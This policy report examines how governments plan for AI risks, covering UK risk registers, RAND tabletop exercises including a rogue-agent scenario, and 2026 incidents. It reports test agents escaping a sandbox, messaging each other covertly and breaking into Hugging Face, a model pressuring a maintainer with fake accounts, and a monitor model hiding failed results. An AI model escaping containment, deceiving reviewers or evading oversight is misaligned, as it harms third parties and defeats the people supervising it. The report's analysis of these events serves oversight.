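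The two-year limit can leave too little time for slow safeguards. If a risk is added to the list only two years before it occurs, and a new law and the staff to enforce it take three years, the safeguard will be a year late. In 2023 the government extended the period to five years for non-malicious risks but kept it at two years for malicious ones, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. An AI model that escaped by accident would presumably fall under the five-year period, and a criminal attack using the same model under the two-year period.

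A bigger obstacle is how the government classifies AI. The Cabinet Office (2023) explained that the 2023 changes would focus the list on acute risks, which are single events that may need an emergency response. The UK Government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022) classifies AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks are enduring problems that gradually weaken the economy or national security, and officials assess them separately.

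The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* notes that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more severe. An AI-driven attack on a power station could therefore fit under an existing entry for cyber attacks, but a model that copies itself across the cloud has no obvious entry. Mengesha and colleagues think the only current British route for such cases is the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests 23 general response capabilities across government. They found no body responsible for working out what AI would add to that list.

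The list also takes time to produce. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the 2023 register used an assessment that officials completed in 2022. A scenario about the next twelve months of AI could be out of date before the public version appeared.

### Too few kinds of disaster

A government can list a risk in its register and still be unprepared for it. Britain had planned for a pandemic before Covid-19 arrived, but its plans assumed influenza. The register encourages such narrow planning because officials assess each risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form it could take. Planning for the worst form of one virus may be poor preparation for a milder form of another.

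The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*, which the Cabinet Office commissioned in 2021, examined how the assessment uses scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that the Academy recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. An AI plan can have a hidden assumption, as the influenza plans did. For example, officials might prepare for theft, escape and misuse of a model but assume in every case that its developer will be honest with them.

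Of the 15 American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the government's list of needed capabilities.

AI planning could easily repeat this pattern with cyber attacks, which are the easiest AI danger to picture and the one with the best data. A grid like the pilot's makes planners consider less familiar scenarios, but only within the threats they chose at the start. The pilot's four threats don't include mass unemployment, which features in two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios.

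### Playing through a crisis

A tabletop exercise puts more pressure on officials than reading a scenario does, because it requires them to make decisions. They talk through their choices in an invented crisis, with limited time and incomplete information, and have to answer colleagues who disagree.

Canada's exercise in 2025 was closer to a guided discussion. On 26 March, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. Their hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers, which made 30 possible futures for 2030. They picked five, favouring the extreme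 ones because governments tend to neglect them:

- AI Stall: progress nearly stops, but people use AI far more widely.
- Precarious Precipice: AI is just short of human level and could leap ahead at any time.
- Hypercompetition: rival companies or states each control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.
- Hyperpower: only one company or state controls a superintelligence.
- Rogue ASI: nobody controls it.

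The group that discussed the stall concluded that wider use of existing AI would be enough to transform national security. The group that imagined an American superintelligence considered nuclear war the main risk, because a rival might strike before it fell too far behind. Participants thought the mere belief that somebody had superintelligence could trigger such a war. When the superintelligence was Chinese, some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. Participants at a workshop in Beijing would presumably have judged the two cases differently, so these answers reflect the participants' perspectives as well as the scenarios.

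Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted the policies into "no regrets" actions, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes emergency protocols, whistleblower protection, and stores of knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. They argue that governments may need to carry out both kinds of policy as soon as possible, since sudden progress could leave no time later. But a government cannot make all the bets at once, since those for the stall include removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while those for the precipice include international limits on how much AI society uses.

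RAND's exercises suit a twelve-month plan better. They are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. RAND calls this format "The Day After". RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts that the format had already been used for nuclear proliferation before RAND applied it to information warfare in 1995.

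*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a single scenario, beginning in spring 2025. In the first round, a cyber attack on cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second round, set a week later, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have started taking over factories.

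The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they thought the attack was an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so players in every run wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres.

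Players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable systems but did not know which ones they were or whether the government could shut them down. They asked for secure communications, backups for services such as finance and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to smash dangerous machines themselves.

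Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run included just one official. When analysts do not know whether the government can shut down a fleet of delivery robots, some department may already know, and the exercise shows which questions to ask it.

Another RAND scenario begins when an AI-designed virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants. Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They were divided over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them.

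RAND's European branch worked with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, on a version of the table-top exercise for Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials in each country play members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model, for large-scale cyber attacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. Ministers also could not independently judge the model's dangers and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

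In the second round, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so this could realistically happen within the period of a one-year plan. The officials also lost time arguing about whether they were in a national crisis. They wanted thresholds for a crisis agreed beforehand, and a review of which critical systems were most exposed, to decide what to protect first.

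The US Army ran a similar exercise in May 2026 with executives from 14 technology companies and members of US Cyber Command. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that it was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war and an enemy's AI was adapting its attacks arguably faster than human defenders could respond. One question was how closely people should supervise the Army's own AI. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the acceptable risk might be higher in a conflict than in peacetime. An army could settle that question in advance, which would be better than arguing about it during an attack.

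The Federation of American Scientists' report of January 2026 followed a policy discussion, without a script or assigned roles, held with the Future of Life Institute at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the meeting. Speakers thought American planning was fragmented and mostly about current AI. They wanted regular wargames on misuse, loss of control, the rapid spread of AI into sensitive areas, and conflicts that AI makes worse. They also distinguished between fighting over AI, for example to stop a rival from getting ahead, and fighting through AI, when fast automated systems turn a misunderstanding into a war. An exercise could test both kinds of conflict, but the meeting is evidence only of what the speakers believed.

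### How far to trust the players

An exercise can reveal that two agencies both expect to be in charge, or that neither does, but not how likely the crisis is. RAND's format also cannot show whether a decision would have worked, because RAND writes the second round beforehand. In that round, the AI agents spread around the world regardless of what the players decided in the first.

The script also shapes what players ask for. Players facing an attack of unknown origin ask for better ways to identify attackers, and those facing a new virus ask for better disease surveillance. A government that ran only cyber exercises would get a long list of cyber needs, much as the American scenarios produced a list that leaned towards terrorism.

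Needs that come up in several exercises deserve more weight. Players in both America and Europe wanted government experts who could analyse an AI model quickly, and both groups lacked a clear picture of which infrastructure was most exposed. But both groups used RAND's format and a cyber attack scenario, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated teams would be. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports running hundreds of these simulations, while the three sets of results described here cover 17 runs.

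Further runs of the exercise would be most useful if the organisers changed one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the Los Angeles scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly. If those players still cannot agree on what to do, faster identification is less useful than the first groups thought, and the money might be better spent on backup systems.

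## What happened when capability jumped: cases from 2026

Unlike RAND's scripted exercises, real incidents can show, at least in part, whether a decision worked. In several incidents in 2026, somebody had early signs of a danger from AI and had to decide what to do. These incidents also give some evidence about D (the damage to an unprepared organisation) and r (the share of that damage that a defence prevents) in the threshold rule.

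### Claude Mythos Preview

The first public sign of the April jump came from the developer, Anthropic. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to a limited group of partners working on defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). A staged release like this lets defenders search their own software for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic's effort to secure critical software was worth more than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

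AISI already had tests ready, so the British government could check the company's claims about the danger for itself. AISI published its results in the week after the announcement. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also took over The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

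AISI also found that Mythos could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers. On 13 May, five weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that a newer version had finished it (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A company that had decided from the April results that its industrial systems were safe for now would have had to reconsider after about a month.

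The time that the restricted release gave defenders depends on which attackers they feared. Anthropic's lead over other developers was five weeks at most. Within days of the release, OpenAI was offering vetted experts a cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By 13 May AISI was comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5, which sceptics quoted by Epoch AI considered its equal on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics took GPT-5.5's scores as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated, but they could also mean that a second company had reached the same dangerous level.

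Criminals who wanted an open-weight model, which nobody could monitor or withdraw, had to wait longer. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months for such models held for Mythos, they would have had an equivalent between August and November. Most defenders therefore probably had a useful delay of months rather than weeks.

A hospital outside Project Glasswing could not use the model. It got a public warning, the ministers' letter eight days later, and whatever fixes its software suppliers produced. Nobody can count the attacks that the restriction prevented, so the case provides little evidence about r. But it does show that a government with its own testers can confirm a company's claim in about a week, which is fast for official work.

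### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had entered part of its systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system", meaning AI models that act on computers by themselves. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

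OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but they reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them pass the test, and broke in to get it. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability.

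The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards dates the first signs to two months before the break-in:

- 8 May: an agent with a task it cannot finish offline tries to reach the internet and fails.
- 26 May: agents succeed. Around this time an internal team notices unauthorised internet access and finds agents leaving each other messages.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alarm. Staff on call trace it to the cyber test and advise that the test need not stop.
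- 5 July: after heavy agent activity crashes a shared server, staff discover that agents have taken control of it. They shut it down and block the routes they know about.
- 7 July: the cyber tests resume.
- 8 July: agents reach the internet again and find a new way to leave messages.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face.
- 19 and 20 July: another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the test and link it to the break-in.

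OpenAI had monitoring tools, staff on call and a sealed environment, and the tools raised alarms. But the people who saw the early signs did not treat them as an emergency, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise in early July how much the agents' messages mattered. The repair was also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents rebuilt their message board by creating folders whose names served as messages.

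An if-then commitment might have helped here. If OpenAI had promised in advance to stop a test whenever an agent reached the internet without permission, it would have had to stop on 26 May, 46 days before the break-in. But agents often do odd things in training, and a company that stopped for each one would get less research done. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

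Hugging Face had no such warning. It detected the intrusion within days, largely with its own AI tools, and found no sign of tampering with its public models. The harm was small compared with what the access allowed. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. A criminal group with the same access might have stolen customers' data or planted code in models that other companies download.

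Planners who look only at one model's test scores may underestimate what a group of agents can do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in a real break-in at a technology company, yet it later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network. The difference may be that many agents at OpenAI shared what they found, so one could continue where another had stopped. Planning around release dates would not have helped either, because the model that did most of the damage was not for sale.

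Accounts differ about when OpenAI knew. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that the company did not know until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Fortune's August account says OpenAI discovered the agents' messages in early July, while the technical report dates the first sighting to late May. These can all be true if some employees saw strange behaviour but nobody connected it with Hugging Face. But OpenAI's investigation of itself moved the first known warning back by more than a month, which outsiders could not have worked out. OpenAI did bring in METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

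On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what it meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, what companies must report after such an incident, and whether that was adequate. She also asked what ministers had discussed with developers about preventing AI from getting round its controls, how confident ministers were in the developers' testing, and whether voluntary promises were still enough or the government was considering new legal duties.

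The question about reporting is probably the most useful for planning. In Mengesha and colleagues' escape scenario, a government first has to learn that something has happened. A government that relied on public announcements would have heard of this attack only after it had ended, on 16 July, and of its source on 21 July. This case was also easier than an escaped model would be, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company could switch them off.

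### When the tester is the risk

AISI had its own incident, also in July, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

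The model misbehaved, but AISI had also run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Both choices are defensible, because testing with safeguards on measures the safeguards as well as the model, and a model without internet access may do worse than one a real attacker would use. Together, though, the two choices left little to stop the model from reaching other people's software. OpenAI's tests had also reduced safeguards, but OpenAI had tried to block internet access.

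AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So testers cannot rely on telling a model what is off limits, and need barriers it cannot cross. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

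AISI is a main source of the British government's warnings. Safer tests could delay those warnings because a realistic sealed network takes a long time to build, as with Zero Energy, which took five months.

### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without a login run commands on a web server. Both flaws were in code that handles nearly every request a PHP site receives.

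In 2024, a developer who was repairing something else noticed the problem behind one of the flaws, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody could find a way to attack it. Every possible repair risked breaking other software, and the security team made decisions by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, a non-profit that pays for much of PHP's development, calls the delay "a structural failure".

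Better AI turned this apparently harmless fault into a dangerous one. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits later audits by Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz with revealing how serious the fault was. Early access to a strong model evidently doesn't guarantee that defenders will find the worst flaw first.

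Other organisations probably have similar faults that engineers noticed but put off fixing because nobody could exploit them. A hospital planning for better AI should look at those faults again, because future attackers may be able to exploit them.

From 11 August the maintainers made the repair their top priority. They were partly prepared, because the foundation had set up a new security team in May and hired more staff over the summer. The foundation says several people could not have worked on the problem full time without its funding, which is plausible, though it is also asking companies for money. AI had added to the workload. Between 1 July and mid-October the security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

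The maintainers kept the flaws secret while they wrote the fix and gave it early to large web hosts, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This worked for about ten weeks. On the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes what followed. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it had deleted the original. Early the next morning, by the foundation's account, the security company Chainguard published software containing the fix, which attackers could study before the official release. The maintainers released the fixes that day, one day early. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

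No wave of mass break-ins had followed by late October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Whittaker (2026), who had expected mass attacks, gives two main reasons in *PHP had a rough week for security*: the big hosts had the fix before the public did, and the flaws were hard to exploit. The security analyst Sanabria found that none of the publicly available attack programs seemed to work, and that the firms with working ones had kept them private. Sanabria concluded, roughly, that "we lucked out so far", which seems right. Giving the hosts the fix early was preparation, but the difficulty of exploiting the flaws was luck, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

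Attackers still exploited the PHP2Shell flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempted attack on 17 October, so somebody had either stolen the details or found the flaw independently. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that "mass activity" began soon after the fixes came out, though this can include many failed attempts. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported on 28 October that attackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, the devices that guard a network's edge, and had entered a network linked to the US government. That breach is serious, but it is targeted espionage rather than an attack on most of the web.

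The danger also continued after October. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. This is a real case of the false-alarm problem. When a warning prompts people to patch and little happens, they may conclude that the warning was wrong.

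A hospital that patched within a day would have been much safer than one that took fourteen days, but neither could have patched in time for the first attack, on 17 October, because no public patch existed. Against that attack, a hospital would have needed another defence, such as a firewall rule, a website it could safely disconnect, or a way to detect an intruder already inside.

### The Department for Work and Pensions

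The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Britain's state pensions and most of its benefits. On the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, it detected an attack on its systems. By shortly after eight the next morning, it had announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that some online services were offline as a precaution. The NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre were already helping.

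The 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could not reach their online accounts, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026). But the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) expected to keep making about 2.5 million payments a day. *UK DWP Cyberattack Disrupts Pension and Benefits Portals* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that some services were still disrupted on 30 November.

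As far as the public could see, the disruption came from the DWP's own decision to disconnect. The same was true of most PHP sites that went offline in October. Disconnecting causes fairly little disruption if a department can still pay pensions with its website off, but a great deal if the website and the payments depend on the same machines. RAND's players in the Los Angeles scenario did not know which systems to disconnect, but the DWP could evidently decide that overnight. It is unknown whether the DWP had prepared for this or the attackers never got near the payment systems.

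The evidence that AI helped the attackers is thin. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was such evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He added that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Two days earlier, Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, had declined to say what caused the incident. The department described it as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access", according to CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026).

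"AI-assisted" could mean that the attackers used a chatbot to write a convincing email, or that agents carried out the whole attack, as they did at Hugging Face. Burnham's comparison is hard to use without the numbers, since three attacks in November after two in six months would make it true. The NCSC may also have started looking harder for signs of AI. But the prime minister has access to intelligence that the public lacks. ThreatRoundup's *UK’s Benefits Department Pulls Online Services After Cyber Incident* (2026) also mentions an NCSC statement from a few days before the attack about a marked rise since September, which fits the claim. AI probably played some part, but the attack might have succeeded without it.

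The government had plenty of general warning. It had sent its own letter to business seven months before the attack. Earlier in the year it had also admitted that it would miss its 2030 target for protecting all public bodies against known weaknesses, and had called the risk to the public sector critically high. These warnings were too general to predict an attack on the department on a Thursday night in November.

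### Warning time against response time

Warning time in the table starts at the first sign that, in hindsight, was clear enough to act on, and ends at the first known attack. For Mythos, where the sign was a new capability rather than an attack, it ends at the date by which a rival model was comparable.

| Case | First clear sign | Warning time | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April: Anthropic announces it | 36 days at most | 8 days to the ministers' letter |
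| Hugging Face | 26 May: OpenAI staff see unauthorised internet access | 46 days | 55 days until OpenAI stops the test |
| PHP flaws | 11 August: maintainers receive a working attack | 67 days | 71 days to the public fix |
| DWP | 26 November: the department detects the attack | None made public | Overnight to take services offline |

In both cases with a long warning and a real fix, the fix came after the first attack, by nine days at Hugging Face and four days for PHP. These gaps do not depend on when the warning is counted from. For PHP, counting from the first signs in 2024 would lengthen the maintainers' warning from 67 days to about two years, but would not change the four-day gap.

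The fast responses were a letter and a disconnection. Neither repaired anything, which is largely why they were fast.

In a sense, the warning also went to the wrong people. OpenAI had 46 days of warning, while Hugging Face had none. PHP's maintainers and the largest hosts had weeks, but the owner of a small website had less than a day between the leak and the fix. Secrecy was sensible for PHP because telling every site owner in August would also have told the attackers. OpenAI's secrecy is much harder to defend, since nobody outside the company knew that its agents had been getting onto the internet since May.

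Four cases and a test accident cannot support much more than this. They are well known because something went wrong or nearly did, so the sample leaves out companies that prepared well and had a quiet year. They also all concern computer security, where defenders can often write a patch in weeks and send it to millions of machines in a day. A fix for a new biological virus would take longer to develop and distribute, and there is no comparable fix for a sudden loss of jobs.

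Most of the facts come from organisations with something at stake. Anthropic benefits if its model seems formidable, and OpenAI if its agents seem to be under control again. Burnham described the DWP attack while arguing for an international agreement on AI. For planners, the most valuable missing fact is how the attackers got into the DWP. If they used a known flaw with an available patch, the ministers' advice in April was right and the department had not followed it. If the flaw was previously unknown, faster patching would not have kept them out.

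## What governments have done so far

Several governments announced measures to deal with the risks of AI between the ministers' letter in April 2026 and the days after the attack on the DWP in late November. Some already exist and a few have a date, but many are promises to look into an issue.

Such a promise can be sensible, but it is not a plan for next year's models. A plan would name a level of future capability, a trigger, who must act, and a deadline. A hypothetical plan might read, "When an open-weight model first solves AISI's Zero Energy network, the Cabinet Secretary will order every department to patch its internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Departments must show by 1 March that they can do this." Without a named level or trigger, officials can easily end up preparing for a repeat of the last incident, because it is the only danger everyone agrees is real.

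### Britain's measures of 12 October

Britain announced a package of measures on 12 October, six months after the letter. The most advanced was a programme that uses frontier AI to defend government systems. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and the government would now extend the work. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, since 1,000 minor ones may matter less than a single flaw that lets attackers into the benefits system. But fixing flaws is useful whatever next year's models can do, and it doesn't require a new law.

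The other measures were at an earlier stage. The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight. It also said it would look at how to identify and report near misses. It would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

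A duty to report near misses could be valuable. Under such a rule, officials could have started asking OpenAI questions in June, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a British rule would have to cover an American company's internal tests, and a bill written mainly for hospitals and utilities may not be the best place for it.

The work on AI agents comes closest to planning for a new kind of emergency. The NCSC and AISI are considering how the government should respond to a serious incident involving agents. Such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally handle, and the Cabinet Office accepted that responding to it would require new expertise and capabilities. Responsibility for the work has been assigned, but the announcement included no completion date or description of the kind of incident that would start the new response.

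In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) explained the thinking behind the package by comparing the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. On this view, a government needs expert staff before it needs more rules, and AISI already has over a hundred experts. The comparison is imperfect, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas the government still asks AI companies to cooperate with AISI.

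Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not name an event that would make legislation necessary. Companies were told not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but each company decides what counts as adequate control.

It is also unclear who would be in charge in a crisis. The Cabinet Office, AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport jointly issued the October announcement, while the Cabinet Office and the business and science department published Narayan's speech. The announcement said that the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce was leading wider work, but not what the taskforce had to produce or by when. Narayan attends cabinet, and on 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

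A committee led by the prime minister can settle disputes between departments quickly, but having one does not establish whom a duty officer should call overnight. Outside government, *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (2026), published by the Institute for Government in December, discussed what Burnham's government could do to get through the risks of AI.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

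Burnham announced the committee on the same day that he published a four-page letter from AISI. Most of the October measures concerned harms that had already happened or nearly happened, but de Zoete and Burnikell wrote mainly about where AI might go next. From the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development.
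2. Nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.
3. As AI systems do more of the research, people may become less able to monitor them.
4. AI capabilities could therefore advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

Some of the evidence for the first step comes from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay. Neither figure measures progress directly. Anthropic's depends on what the company counts as leading a piece of work, and OpenAI's reflects the value of using the agents rather than what they discovered. Still,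 the size of Anthropic's increase over six months is hard to explain by definitions alone.

AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is relevant to the second and third steps. If people cannot read everything that AI agents do, they will probably use other AI models to check it. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The rate may have risen because the written reasoning made bad behaviour look justified. The model also hid failed results from reviewers. In 85% of runs it suspected that it was being tested, so it may behave differently when it does not suspect a test.

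De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far the automation of research would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involvement. Their conclusion begins "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", and describes what "could" happen. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. That is weaker than evidence that the methods will fail, but governments normally require evidence that something is safe, such as a new bridge, before they allow its use.

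The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published a day after the date on the letter, is similarly cautious. It explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. The main problem it raises for planners is that, if research speeds up, new models may arrive faster than anyone can measure what they can do, assess the risks and test the safeguards. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests this has already begun.

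The warning lost some of its caution as it spread. A Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed to the letter the view that self-improvement without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". But in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the MP who questioned him, those words appear to be the prime minister's own, spoken just after he read out a passage about uncertainty. Burnham read AISI's main caveat to the committee, but his office's statement that afternoon said instead that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected". That is not quite true, since *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than actually happened.

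The letter gives planners a better idea of what to worry about than the April letter did. But the published passages contain no probability, so a department still cannot use them in the threshold rule. "Highly uncertain" might mean 10% or 60%, and a department would respond quite differently to each. AISI could have given a range, as Sentinel did for a very costly cyber attack.

### Burnham's response and the G20

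The domestic measures that Burnham announced on 30 November were mostly about the DWP. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he ordered an urgent investigation of the attack, an expert-led review to find lessons for other departments, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government will also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment only commits it to review whether the new rules should cover government services. The bill would make organisations such as hospitals and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is not yet settled whether a department like the DWP would have to do the same.

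The autumn budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This was in addition to £200 million from the last spending review.

The table shows how far each British measure had got by early December 2026.

| Measure | Stage | Next date announced |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of new models | Under way | None needed |
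| AI to find flaws in government systems | Two pilots, now being extended | None |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | At work | None |
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced | None |
| Response to incidents involving AI agents | NCSC and AISI working on it | None |
| Reporting of near misses | Under consideration | None |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Promised | 9 December 2026 |
| International standards for AI | First outline in October | Before the G20 meets on 14–15 December |
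| G20 agreement on AI | Proposed | 2027, with a leaders' summit in November |

The G20 agreement is the most ambitious item. Britain takes over the presidency of this group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Narayan's argument for working internationally is that developers increasingly distribute capable models openly, so no country can protect itself alone. Burnham proposed four principles as a starting point:

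- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, perhaps by working inside the companies.
- AI serves the public good, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

METR's stay at Anthropic was an early trial of the third principle. In the committee, Byrne raised Anthropic's cuts to METR's report and asked whether the companies would accept the prime minister's principles. Burnham replied that people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but a company that wants rules in general may still object to an inspector publishing its data.

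The second principle is awkward for Britain, which has not yet decided whether to make developers report incidents and near misses at home. Britain could more easily ask other countries to require such reports if it already did so itself.

Timing may be the bigger problem, because the leaders do not meet until November 2027, nineteen months after the ministers told companies to prepare for a year of rapid gains. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace the best human researchers during 2027, so this could happen before the leaders sign an agreement. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. The standards AISI promised before the December meeting in Miami may matter more over the next year than the compact, because testers and companies can start using them before any government signs it.

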